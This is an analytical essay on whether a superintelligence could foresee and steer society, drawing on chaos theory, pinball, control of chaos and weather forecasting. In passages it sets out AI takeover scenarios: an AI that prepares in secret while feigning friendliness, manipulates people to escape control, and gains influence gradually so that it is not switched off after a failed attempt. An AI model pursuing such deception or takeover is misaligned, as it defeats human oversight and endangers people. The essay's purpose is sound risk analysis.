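# Can superior intelligence control a civilization? Prediction, planning and the limits set by uncertainty

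## The claim of total control and the objection from uncertainty

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how much control a superintelligence could gain over human society. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though physical law still binds it. Some accounts suppose that such a system could work out in advance what a society will do and then steer it to any outcome the system chose. Critics reply that societies, markets and weather contain uncertainty that no planner can eliminate by computation. A planner here is any person, institution or machine that chooses actions to bring about a chosen state of society, such as a Soviet ministry in the past or a central bank today. How much control is possible affects both how dangerous one should expect advanced AI to be and how much good one should hope for from it, since limits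 on its ability to steer a society would apply to ruin and plenty alike.

The idea of total foresight is much older than computers. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and can carry out the calculation. For such an intellect "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". He reasoned that every event has a cause, so the present state of the universe is the effect of the state before it and the cause of the state after it. Whoever knows one state completely, along with the laws, can therefore compute all the others. Laplace held that a molecule of air follows its path as strictly as a planet does, and he applied the same reasoning to human choices.

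Laplace's evidence came from astronomy. Edmond Halley had predicted that the comet of 1682 would return around the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would come closest to the Sun near the beginning of April. It did so within about a month of that date.

Later readers tend to forget that Laplace introduces the intellect, in a book about probability, to explain why people need probabilities. The human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from this intellect and has to reason from a mixture of knowledge and ignorance. Laplace also describes the intellect as knowing the future, but not as changing it.

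### Total control, a decisive advantage, a useful edge

Laplace imagined an intelligence that could predict the world but did not control it. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes the further step to control before disputing it. On this argument, if the world is as predictable as Laplace thought, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to exploit that regularity and excel at anything. The strongest form of the argument is the claim of total control, which holds that enough intelligence would let a system foresee society in detail and bring about whatever outcome it chose.

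People who worry about superintelligence often mean a decisive advantage, which is weaker than total control. It is a lead over all rivals large enough to impose one's will on them. A system with such a lead might win a war or seize a government and still be unable to predict next month's stock market. A useful edge is weaker still. A system with one forecasts and plans somewhat better than the best humans but can't dictate to anyone.

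The claim that a superintelligent AI could have total control appears mostly in conversation. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, retells a typical story. An AI shut in a box makes a remark that slightly changes the listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow, which ends in tiny factories with the power to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls the story ridiculous because an unpredictable process somewhere along the chain will break the plan, and adds that few people's views on AI risk depend on the story. One reader of the newsletter Understanding AI did defend the premise, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent AI with an incredible amount of computing power would simulate any complex system perfectly from its initial conditions. A reply in the same discussion said that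 superintelligent does not mean godlike, and that chaos theory applies to humans and squirrels alike.

The books that made the case for danger claim less than this. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing covers reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition. Social manipulation covers winning support, escaping human control and getting people to adopt a course of action. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, a standard that compares the AI with other agents and doesn't require omniscience. The takeover scenario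 in the same chapter fits this reading. The AI improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and then acts openly, perhaps killing the humans at the outset, which it would hardly need to do if it could foresee and steer everyone's conduct.

Summaries sometimes state the claim more strongly. KIT's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a seminar reconstruction of the argument, says the early superintelligence would have the means to bring "any resources on earth, including humans, under its control". This claim is still about who holds the resources, although "including humans" brings it close to a claim of total control.

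In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) predict human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence, but their definition of superintelligence allows for limits. They define intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world, and a superintelligence as much more capable than any human at almost every such problem where there is room for substantial improvement. A footnote explains this caveat with the example of aliens who have a billion extra years of thinking but still could not beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that an AI's self-improvement would at some point hit physical limits.

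But the footnote's claim that the limit applies only to very tiny games is a little hasty. Heninger and Johnson point out that a task can leave little room to improve on human performance either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or because it is so hard that nobody, however intelligent, can do it well. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition allows for tasks of the hard kind, but the footnote deals only with the easy kind. The two sides disagree mostly about how much of politics and economics is too hard in this sense.

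So hardly anyone defends total control as stated, and some who fear a takeover explicitly give it up. The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* concedes that chaos limits what such a system could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity, since an AI need only beat humans. The objection from uncertainty still bears on this weaker claim that an AI could outsmart humanity, because strategizing and social manipulation consist largely of forecasting what people and institutions will do. If people are hard to forecast, being better at those two skills helps less, and an AI seeking power would have to rely more on hacking, weapons or money.

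*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who disputes the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom reasons that humans became dominant through a slight enlargement of the ape brain's faculties. Davis answers that a much larger growth in brains before humans brought no such dominance. A superintelligence might be to people as a man is to a mouse, or only as an elephant is to a mouse. Davis shows that we can't infer the gain in power from the gain in intelligence. However, the same history also fits the view that power jumps once brains pass some threshold, and there may or may not be further thresholds above the human level.

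### Why more reasoning may buy less and less

Francis Heylighen (2026) makes the objection from uncertainty in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He grants that more computing greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as proving theorems, writing code or playing chess. But most decisions concern societies, people, weather, markets or ecosystems. These systems are partly random, their components depend on one another, information about them is incomplete, and new disturbances and inventions keep arriving. Extra reasoning in such domains brings diminishing returns because reliable information runs out. Once a planner has drawn every conclusion the evidence supports, thinking longer adds nothing.

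Heylighen uses crime as an example. Crime statistics combined with social and economic data may reveal roughly where and when offences are likely. But no system, however intelligent, could predict which individual will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has reliable data on the moment-to-moment feelings and circumstances that lead a person to commit one. Heylighen draws on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that many practical tasks contain an irreducible error that even very capable AI cannot remove, and concludes that computation alone is unlikely to confer "near-omniscient power". This conclusion still allows for some useful advantage. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued for a similar limit on what intelligence adds to long-term strategy.

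Heylighen says that existential risk scenarios in general assume near-omniscience, which is unfair to the books just described. But the mechanism does not depend on this claim, and it also applies, to some degree, to a decisive advantage.

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), treats the same question as one about economics. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and expects a great deal from the technology, so the agreement is worth noticing. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does not help much. Amodei proposes to think of intelligence like this, as one input whose marginal return depends on the others, and guesses at five factors that would limit it:

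- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals develop at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex or chaotic, and an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast of them only slightly.
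- Humans impose constraints, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws set hard bounds, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that it takes to erase a bit of information.

Amodei rejects two extremes: that a superhuman AI would transform the world within seconds or days, and that it would add very little because data and society limit the speed of progress. A limit that is fixed this year may be overcome within a decade, because intelligence can be used to build a bigger particle accelerator or invent a laboratory test that replaces an animal trial. In a LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one critic thought even this view too cautious, and asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up the bottlenecks or get around them. The question is fair for slow clinical trials, but not for the speed of light or for chaotic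 systems, where there is a mathematical reason to be confident that the limit will hold.

Amodei and Heylighen do disagree about whether an AI could get the data it lacks. Heylighen argues that a system cannot learn about the world beyond the data it already holds by working on itself, and that no independent AI, whatever its computing power, could gather the missing data on its own. Amodei objects to the picture of AI as a tool that only analyses data others bring to it. He expects a capable system to design experiments and run them, by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do. Amodei seems to be right on this point, because Heylighen's argument holds only for computation, and a system with instruments, money and helpers can do more than compute. It would still have to wait for results, and it could not collect records of things that nobody can measure.

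The constraint from humans is also different when the subject is control. Amodei has in mind an AI that respects the law and does not want to harm anyone. As he acknowledges, an AI without those scruples would not be bound in this way. People could then constrain it only by resisting it.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Some uncertainty is reducible, meaning that better data, models or reasoning could remove it, and some is not. A bystander's uncertainty about a coin toss is reducible. The bystander gives heads and tails even odds. But suppose the coin will be caught at the height where it left the thumb, and a fast camera films the first few centimetres of its flight. The film shows the coin rising at 2.45 metres per second and turning over 40 times a second. Gravity slows its rise by 9.8 metres per second every second, so it rises for a quarter of a second and falls for another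 quarter. In that half second it makes 20 full turns and lands with the same face up as at the start. This forecast is wrong only if the count is off by more than a quarter of a turn, or 1.25 percent of 20. A camera and a computer that keep the combined error below one percent can therefore predict the result with near certainty.

There is no film of tomorrow's toss yet, and the coin's speed and spin will depend on how a particular thumb moves, which depends on muscles, nerves and whether somebody interrupts. Even today's toss becomes much harder to predict if the coin lands on a stone floor, because a tiny difference in the angle at which the rim strikes makes a large difference in where the coin goes next. Irreducible uncertainty is what remains whatever data and computing power the planner could in practice obtain. It remains even if the thumb obeys laws, as Laplace would have insisted,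 because the planner cannot get the measurements. The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty moves as instruments improve. No instrument in 1814 could have filmed the coin.

Heninger and Johnson list several sources of small uncertainties in prediction: instruments of finite precision, theories applied beyond the range in which they have been tested, rounding in the calculation, outside forces that the model omits, and, at the smallest scale, heat and quantum effects. Effort can reduce only some of these. They answer Laplace that although exact knowledge of the present might yield exact knowledge of the future, approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's present state does not allow even approximate prediction beyond a short time. They assume a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power, constrained only by physics, so any limit they find also applies to less capable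 systems. Patterns and averages often remain predictable when particular events do not, and Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

How much better than people a superintelligence could forecast therefore depends on how much of today's uncertainty is reducible. That differs from one subject to the next, and general argument cannot settle it. At least five obstacles stand in the way of a planner who wants to foresee or direct a society:

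- Small errors grow. In a chaotic system, which follows fixed laws but multiplies tiny differences exponentially, foresight gets expensive: if errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely buys about ten more days.
- Data are missing, as with the thoughts of Heylighen's future offender. Sometimes better instruments would supply them, and sometimes nobody could ever collect them.
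- There are too many options to compute. A plan with 100 steps and 10 choices at each step has 10<sup>100</sup> versions, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.
- People react to forecasts and policies about them, which is known as reflexivity. Traders who learn of a pattern in prices trade on it, and their trades tend to erase it.
- Some events are genuinely new. Nobody could have forecast the telephone in full working detail without thereby inventing it.

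Heylighen puts great weight on the number of options, arguing that they could not all be searched even if every particle in the universe were a computer. Taken alone, this argument is probably the weakest of the five. No chess program can search every possible game, yet the best machine has been better at chess than the best human since 1997, as AI Impacts notes. Heylighen is arguing against a machine that must find the best possible plan for a single fixed goal, but a planner competing with people needs only a better plan than theirs. Heylighen also holds that living minds and language models avoid searching every option by attending to what is relevant. A superintelligence could presumably do the same.

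### Prediction and control

Everything so far concerns prediction, which means stating in advance what a system will do or how likely each outcome is. Control means acting on a system so that it ends in or stays near a chosen state. Yudkowsky and Soares use "steering" to mean roughly the same thing.

A household thermostat controls a room's temperature while predicting almost nothing. If it is set to 20 degrees, it turns the heater on when the temperature falls to 19.5 and off when it reaches 20.5. It works the same way whether a frost, an open door or the departure of ten guests cooled the room, because it corrects an error soon after the error appears and before it grows large. This repeated measurement and correction is called feedback, and it removes the need to forecast the whole evening.

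Feedback can keep a room warm only if the thermometer measures the right thing, often enough for how fast the room cools, and the heater can add heat faster than the room loses it. If the windows are open in January and the heater is too small, the room will get cold however intelligent the thermostat is.

Prediction without control is just as common. Clairaut predicted when the comet would return but could not delay it. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes this point against Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that a weather model that can run experiments will be more accurate than one that cannot, but still does not control the weather.

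When Heninger and Johnson's essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed, several commenters objected that it treated intelligence as only prediction. One argued that a sensible agent would make plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. Another held that no agent can control more than it can predict. The thermostat is a counterexample if this means long-range prediction. It is not a counterexample to the weaker claim that control requires prediction one step ahead, because a thermostat works only because its maker could predict that the heater would warm the room.

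The commenters also noted that control over a chaotic system lasts only as long as the controller keeps intervening, and that other controllers may push back. People close to events, who notice a disturbance early and correct it quickly, can cancel the efforts of a far more intelligent agent unless it finds a way to disable them.

In their online supplement *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which pushing back fails. The chess program Stockfish steers a game toward checkmate whatever clever moves its human opponent finds, and it does not have to know those moves in advance. But in chess both players can see the whole position, the rules never change, and nobody can bring in a new piece. None of this is true of a society, so although the example shows that control is possible without detailed foresight, it does not show how far such control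 extends beyond chess.

The same three questions apply whether the planner is a pinball player, a weather service, a Soviet ministry or an invading army. What did more intelligence or computing achieve? What obstacle kept it from achieving more? Did control require prediction at all?

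## Pinball: what cannot be predicted may still be controlled

In pinball, a player launches a steel ball onto a sloping board full of obstacles and uses two flippers at the bottom to keep it from falling out. The game is simple enough that we can calculate how quickly predictions of the ball's path become unreliable. Heninger (2023) made this calculation for AI Impacts, in the same investigation as *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, and argued from it that chaos limits the skill of any player, however intelligent. The calculation is nearly right, but the conclusion about skill is much more doubtful.

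### Twelve bounces

Heninger uses a simplified game in which the board is flat and frictionless, the ball never loses speed, and the only obstacles are three round disks arranged in a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between neighbouring disks is 5 centimetres. The player tries to launch the ball so that it bounces between the disks for as long as possible, but can't touch it after the launch. A real machine is more complicated and so even harder to predict.

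Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, its surface faces slightly different directions at the two points where they hit, and these directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. Each ball leaves the disk at the same angle at which it arrived, which doubles the difference, so the paths separate at an angle of at least 2d/R. Once the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With Heninger's numbers, 2L/R is 5, so the distance between the balls grows at least fivefold with each bounce. The true factor is higher because a glancing hit spreads the paths further and because the paths are no longer parallel when they reach the second disk.

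Now let d be the error in someone's knowledge of where a single ball is. After n bounces, the error is 5<sup>n</sup> times its starting size. The forecast is worthless once the error is as large as the disk's radius, since a ball that should hit the middle of the disk might then miss it altogether. This gives the number of bounces that anyone can foresee:

n = log(disk size / starting error) / log 5

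Heninger starts with an error the size of an atom, 10<sup>-10</sup> metres. Twelve bounces multiply it by about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres.

| Starting error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 0.1 millimetre, about the width of a hair | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 0.1 nanometre, about the width of an atom | 11.9 |

Measuring to the width of an atom instead of a hair is a millionfold improvement in precision, but it extends the forecast by only 8.6 bounces. Another millionfold improvement would add another 8.6. Faster computers would not help, because the geometry is simple enough to trace with a straightedge and compass, and the forecast is limited only by the precision of the measurement.

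### How fast errors grow, and how small they can start

The Lyapunov exponent, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, expresses the same idea for any system. It is the average rate at which a very small error grows. If an error d<sub>0</sub> becomes roughly d<sub>0</sub>e<sup>λt</sup> after a time t, then λ is the exponent, and a positive λ is the usual mark of chaos. In Heninger's pinball, λ is at least the natural logarithm of 5, or 1.6 per bounce. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of size D can see ahead for a time

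T = (1/λ) × ln(D / d<sub>0</sub>)

The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time an error takes to grow about 2.7 times. It varies enormously between systems. According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), errors double within 5 to 10 milliseconds in one network of guinea pig neurons, and within 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in a human brain during an epileptic seizure. The slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may also be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks its Lyapunov time is unlikely to be less than 100,000 years, so chaos there doesn't limit forecasts on a human timescale. We therefore can't determine how far ahead a system can be predicted just from knowing that it is chaotic.

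Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how many bounces a planner can predict by using finer instruments. The formula alone sets no such limit. The more precisely anyone fixes an object's position, the less definite its velocity becomes, so the starting error can't shrink to zero. Heninger takes the smallest possible error to be the size of an atom and concludes that nobody, with any technology, could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces. Treating the ball as a quantum wave does not help, because the centre of the wave follows the ordinary path while its width grows at the rate given by the Lyapunov exponent. Soon after the twelfth bounce, the ball has some chance of being almost anywhere on the board, and nobody can use the theory to predict where it will be.

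Heninger sets this floor too high, because the quantum limit depends on mass and a pinball weighs about 80 grams. Fixing the ball's position to the width of an atom makes its velocity uncertain by less than 10<sup>-23</sup> metres per second, which is too little to matter. If the ball takes a tenth of a second to travel between disks, the best compromise between position and velocity leaves an error of around 10<sup>-17</sup> metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. The mistake does little harm to Heninger's case, since correcting it only moves the limit from 12 bounces to about 22. On any real machine, rough surfaces, air and heat would ruin the forecast well before the twelfth bounce.

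### From prediction to skill

Heninger argues that if you cannot predict what will happen, you "cannot plan a strategy that allows ...". Some people are nevertheless far better at pinball than others, and Heninger answers this objection by describing how professionals play. They catch the ball on a flipper, hold it there, and shoot it up a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flippers. This lets them score in the predictable parts of the board and keep the ball out of the chaotic parts. Heninger finds the result rather boring to watch, and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

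Heninger thinks this way of playing confirms that chaos limits skill. The essayist Gwern replied that it refutes the claim. The calculation describes a ball that nobody is playing, so it shows nothing about skill, and Heninger would have drawn the same conclusion if the answer had been 120 bounces. According to Gwern, the best players can go for days without losing a ball and stop only because they get tired. Even if "days" is an exaggeration, Gwern is right about the logic. Unpredictability limits a player who has to send the ball among the disks and then leave it alone, but not the score of a player who can keep the ball away from them.

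Gwern also argues that speed, force and foresight can substitute for one another. A controller that reacts very fast can manage with poor predictions and weak pushes. The hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds if left alone, and the systems that hold it in place are very fast but not especially clever. A Japanese laboratory built a robot hand that beats people at rock-paper-scissors without modelling how they choose. A high-speed camera detects which shape the opponent's hand is forming, and the robot forms the winning shape in time.

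The same trade works among Heninger's three disks. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within 0.01 millimetres, and an electromagnet can push it back to within 0.01 millimetres of its intended path after every bounce. The error grows to about 0.05 millimetres by the next disk, the magnet corrects it, and the ball can keep bouncing for as long as the corrections continue. If the magnet acts only after every fourth bounce, the error reaches 6 millimetres, and the magnet has to push much harder. If it waits for the fifth, the error is 3 centimetres and the ball may already have escaped from between the disks. So the formula for how far ahead a forecaster can predict also gives the longest time a controller can wait between corrections.

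Gwern's reply ends by arguing that someone who badly needed a high score would break the rules. They could drag the ball around with a magnet, open the cabinet and switch on the operator's mode, reprogram the chips, glue a false number over the display, or pay a professional to play. Chaos theory has no bearing on these tricks. But they depend on getting at the machine while its owner isn't watching, and the false number would be useless to someone who needed the ball itself to stay in play. The pinball example doesn't show whether a planner has that kind of access to a society.

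### How to control chaos with small pushes

Physicists have studied this problem under the name "control of chaos" since Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to turn chaotic motion into regular motion by making tiny adjustments to one setting of the system, such as a voltage. Their method relies on a peculiarity of chaotic systems. Among the irregular paths that such a system can take, there are infinitely many that repeat exactly. A system placed precisely on one of these cycles would follow it forever. The cycles are unstable, so the system never stays on one by itself, much as a pencil never stays balanced on its point. But because the cycles already exist, the controller doesn't have to force the system into a new kind of motion and only has to stop it from falling off. The procedure has six steps:

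1. Record how the system behaves. The controller does not need to know its equations. A long series of measurements of one quantity is enough, because the present reading and a few earlier ones together identify the system's state. The controller then notes the state once per circuit, each time it passes a chosen checkpoint. A cycle that repeats after one circuit shows up as a single point to which the system keeps returning.
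2. Find several unstable cycles in the record and choose the one that serves the purpose best.
3. Measure what happens near the chosen point. Errors in one direction shrink from one circuit to the next, and errors in another direction grow. Measure also how far the point moves when the setting changes slightly.
4. Wait until the system wanders close to the point by itself.
5. Change the setting for one circuit, by just enough to cancel the growing part of the error.
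6. Put the setting back. The rest of the error shrinks without help. Repeat the correction whenever noise pushes the system away.

The fifth step is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that errors grow fivefold per circuit, as in pinball, and that the system is 0.1 millimetres to the right of the target. Left alone, it would be 0.5 millimetres to the right after the next circuit. The controller changes the setting so that the balance point shifts 0.125 millimetres to the right. The system is now 0.025 millimetres to the left of the temporary balance point, and over the next circuit this distance grows fivefold, to 0.125 millimetres, which puts the system exactly on the original target. The correction uses the same instability that ruins long forecasts, and the controller predicts only one circuit ahead. In general, if errors grow by a factor u per circuit, the balance point has to move by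 u/(u − 1) times the present error.

Ott and colleagues tested the method in a computer simulation of the Hénon map, a pair of short equations that produce chaos. The system wandered before settling close to the chosen point. When they added random noise, it stayed there most of the time, with occasional bursts of chaos before the method regained control. Weaker noise made these bursts rarer. Experimenters soon confirmed that the method worked on a physical system, according to the review *The Control of Dynamical Systems*.

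Chaos can even help a controller. Small adjustments to a system in a stable cycle change that cycle only slightly. A chaotic system has many unstable cycles, and the controller can switch between them without rebuilding the system. Ott and colleagues speculated that brains might need chaos for this reason. AI Impacts describes something similar in rabbits, whose smell-processing neurons normally fire chaotically. When a rabbit meets a smell it has learned, the firing becomes regular and seems to follow one of the unstable cycles, with a different cycle for each smell.

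The method's main drawback is the waiting in the fourth step. The smaller the adjustments the controller can make, the closer the system has to come to its target before they are any use, and cutting their maximum size tenfold lengthens the average wait more than tenfold. Later researchers developed ways of guiding a system towards its target instead of waiting, which the review *The control of chaos* covers under the name of targeting. Waiting also assumes that the system will return and that nothing terrible will happen in the meantime. A pinball that leaves the three disks may drop straight between the flippers. The 1990 method also does not apply directly to frictionless pinball, which belongs to a class of systems that lose no energy, called Hamiltonian. *Controlling Hamiltonian chaos* extends the method to these systems.

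The controller's speed also matters, because some systems complete a circuit before it can measure, calculate and act. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) deals with such systems by calculating the correction one or more circuits in advance. A slow controller therefore has to predict further ahead than a fast one, as we would expect from Gwern's argument.

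A controller with enough force may not need to measure anything. A rigid pendulum can balance upright above its pivot, but the slightest disturbance makes it fall. If the pivot shakes up and down fast enough, the pendulum stays up, and it returns to upright after a light push. The physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained why in 1951. When the rod leans, each shake pushes it alternately towards the vertical and away from it. The rod leans slightly further during the half of the shake that pushes it towards the vertical, so that push has the larger effect. For a weight on a light rod 20 centimetres long, with a pivot that moves 1 centimetre either way, about 32 shakes per second are enough. The motor that shakes the pivot has no sensor and no model of the pendulum, although this problem is easier than pinball because the upright pendulum is unstable but not chaotic.

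### When long-range forecasts lose their value

These examples come from physics, but economists have studied a similar question. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, asked how much long-range forecasts are worth to people who must plan under uncertainty but can change course later. Great uncertainty about the distant future does not by itself make better long-range forecasts very valuable, though commentators often assume it does. What is far away today will be close later, and short-range forecasts will cover it by then.

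In their model, set out in a 2018 draft, a decision-maker chooses a number in every period, such as how much a firm should produce. The best choice keeps changing for reasons outside the decision-maker's control. The penalty for a wrong choice is half the square of its distance from the best one. The penalty for changing course is α/2 times the square of the change, where a larger α means a less flexible decision-maker. Moving 4 units at once therefore brings a penalty of 8α, while moving 1 unit in each of four periods brings a total penalty of only 2α. This assumption makes long-range forecasts more useful, since a decision-maker who knows early that a large change is coming can spread it out.

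Millner and Heyen then gave the decision-maker a fixed total amount of forecasting precision and asked how best to divide it between the near and the distant future. The best division gave most of it to forecasts one to four periods ahead. Forecasts more than ten periods ahead got very little, even when changing course was very expensive and the distant future was much more uncertain than the near one. They say they could hardly have guessed this result in advance. If one ignores that later forecasts will replace earlier ones, the same model often makes long-range forecasts look more valuable than short-range ones.

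Long-range forecasts remain valuable to people who can't adjust. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, gives the example of farmers, who have to choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it two months later. Millner's *Climate prediction for adaptation* (2012) likewise found, in a model of adaptation to climate change, that inflexible users depend more heavily on accurate predictions.

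Someone trying to take over a society differs from the decision-maker in this model in two ways. First, the model assumes that the world changes independently of the decision-maker's actions, and Millner and Heyen warn that its lessons apply less to actors large enough to change their own surroundings. Second, a mistake in the model causes a loss but never prevents the decision-maker from trying again. An AI might be switched off after a failed first attempt at a takeover, which would put it in the farmer's position. It would then have good reason to want long-range forecasts, but chaos might make them impossible. An AI that gained influence gradually, and could retreat from any step that went badly, would need such forecasts much less.

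### Does the argument prove too much?

Another reply to the argument from chaos is that it would also apply to humans. If chaos is common, planning requires prediction, and nobody can predict chaotic systems, then humans should not be able to plan either. Yet people have travelled to the Moon and live through winters in Antarctica. So either the world must contain a great deal of order that a planner can exploit, or there must be ways to work around the disorder.

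This is a good reply to the claim that chaos makes ambitious plans impossible. It works less well against the claim that chaos limits certain skills, because a limit can apply to humans and machines alike. It then matters how far below the limit humans are. A careful person who can place a pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for about three bounces. A machine with atomic precision could predict about twelve, but no amount of further intelligence would let it predict fifty.

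To argue that chaos protects humanity from a smarter planner, one must also show that people have already found most of the order there is to find, so that the planner would have little left to use. Nobody has shown this, and it fits poorly with the common expectation that science and technology still have far to go. AI Impacts itself concedes that people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable.

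A machine could also beat people without predicting anything better than they do. A pinball player that was as skilled as the best human but never got tired, distracted or ill would win almost every tournament, and copies of it could enter them all at once. AI Impacts accepts part of this, noting that an AI could outplay a human at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the board.

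### Contact, speed and leverage

Chaos still restricts what a controller can do from a distance. A controller can use small pushes to send a chaotic system almost anywhere only if it knows the system's state and dynamics very precisely and keeps intervening. This qualifies the claim, made by one commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay, that chaotic systems are "steerable" because small causes have large effects. A controller that pushes once and then stops has to rely on a long forecast, as in the story of the boxed AI and the tone of voice.

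Even a controller in contact with the system fails if its corrections come too late or are too weak. The magnet over the three disks has to act before the error grows too large for it to correct, and a magnet half as strong has to act sooner. Similarly, AI Impacts states that the controller must be able to send in a signal of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and must do so faster than the Lyapunov time. An electromagnet can meet the first condition with a steel ball but not with a glass one, however well its operator understands pinball.

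AI Impacts doubts that anyone could meet these conditions for a human brain. If chaos in the brain amplifies the random motion of atoms up to the level of behaviour, a controller would have to make corrections at the scale of atoms, inside the skull, more than once a second. If the randomness averages out at an intermediate level, such as the firing of neurons, then the disturbances that matter come mostly from outside the brain, where another person or a machine might control them. The evidence does not settle which is true, and the answer may differ between parts of the brain and from one moment to the next. But a manipulator seldom needs to control a whole brain. Someone who wants a person to sign a contract, for example, needs the signature but does not need to control how each neuron fires.

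## Weather forecasting: what more computing has bought

People have tested more predictions about the weather than about any other chaotic system. Forecasters have checked their forecasts against the actual weather every day for decades, and over that time their computers have become more than a million times faster. We can therefore measure fairly precisely how much computing improves prediction. Weather forecasting is also relevant to control, because some of the first people to simulate the weather on a computer hoped to change it.

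### Predicting the stable, controlling the unstable

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the early electronic computers, had this hope. The physicist Freeman Dyson described it in words often attributed to von Neumann himself: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." According to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, Dyson wrote them from memory to convey the idea of a talk that von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950.

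In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann argued that people could melt ice fields by spreading thin layers of coloured matter on them, for about what it cost to build the railways. He thought they might also weaken hurricanes or turn back incoming polar air. The main difficulty, he thought, was predicting the effects of such interventions in detail, which science would soon be able to do. Control would have to wait until such predictions were possible, and he expected both within a few decades.

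Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, discovered the obstacle by accident. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Chaos* (1994), one winter day in 1960 he wanted to rerun part of a simulation that crudely represented the atmosphere with a dozen equations. To save time, he typed in numbers from the middle of an earlier printout. The computer stored six decimal places but printed only three, so the new run began with a tiny error. It stayed close to the old run for a while, then diverged until the two had nothing in common.

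Lorenz published the general result in 1963, using an even simpler model of a fluid heated from below. In all of the model's solutions, slightly different starting states can develop into very different ones, and almost none of the solutions ever repeat. RealClimate's *Butterflies, tornadoes and climate modelling* (2008) traces the famous butterfly to the title of a 1972 paper, in which Lorenz asked whether a flap of its wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

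### Why halving the error buys less each time

In the 1963 model, as in pinball, each halving of the starting error extends the forecast by the same amount of time, so a forecaster who could keep halving the error could predict as far ahead as they liked.

In 1969 Lorenz made a different and more pessimistic argument. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and the smaller ones develop faster. A thundercloud develops in about an hour, a storm system over several days. An error in the small motions soon ruins the forecast at that size, then spreads to motions about twice as large, where it grows more slowly, and so on up to the storm systems. Better measurements remove errors only down to some smaller size, and the remaining errors grow faster than the ones removed. Lutsko (2019), in *Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?*, imagines a model and observations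 accurate to 10 kilometres, with forecasts that become useless once the errors reach 100 kilometres. Improving the accuracy to 5 kilometres keeps the forecasts useful for a little longer, and improving it again to 2.5 kilometres adds less time than the first improvement did.

A short calculation shows where this leads. In the kind of turbulence that matters here, the difference in wind speed across an eddy is proportional to the cube root of its width L. The time the eddy takes to turn over is its width divided by that speed, so it is proportional to L<sup>2/3</sup>. An eddy half as wide turns over in 0.63 of the time, and we can assume that errors escape from it to larger eddies faster by the same factor. Suppose that the first halving, from 10 kilometres to 5, buys three hours:

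| Finest detail measured | Extra time from this halving | Total gained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 3.0 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 2.5 km | 1.9 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 1.25 km | 1.2 hours | 6.1 hours |
| 0.63 km | 0.75 hours | 6.8 hours |
| All further halvings together | 1.3 hours | 8.1 hours |

The total cannot exceed 3 / (1 − 0.63), or 8.1 hours, however fine the measurements become. Lorenz estimated that nobody could predict individual clouds for more than about an hour, storm systems for more than a few days, or the largest motions for more than a few weeks.

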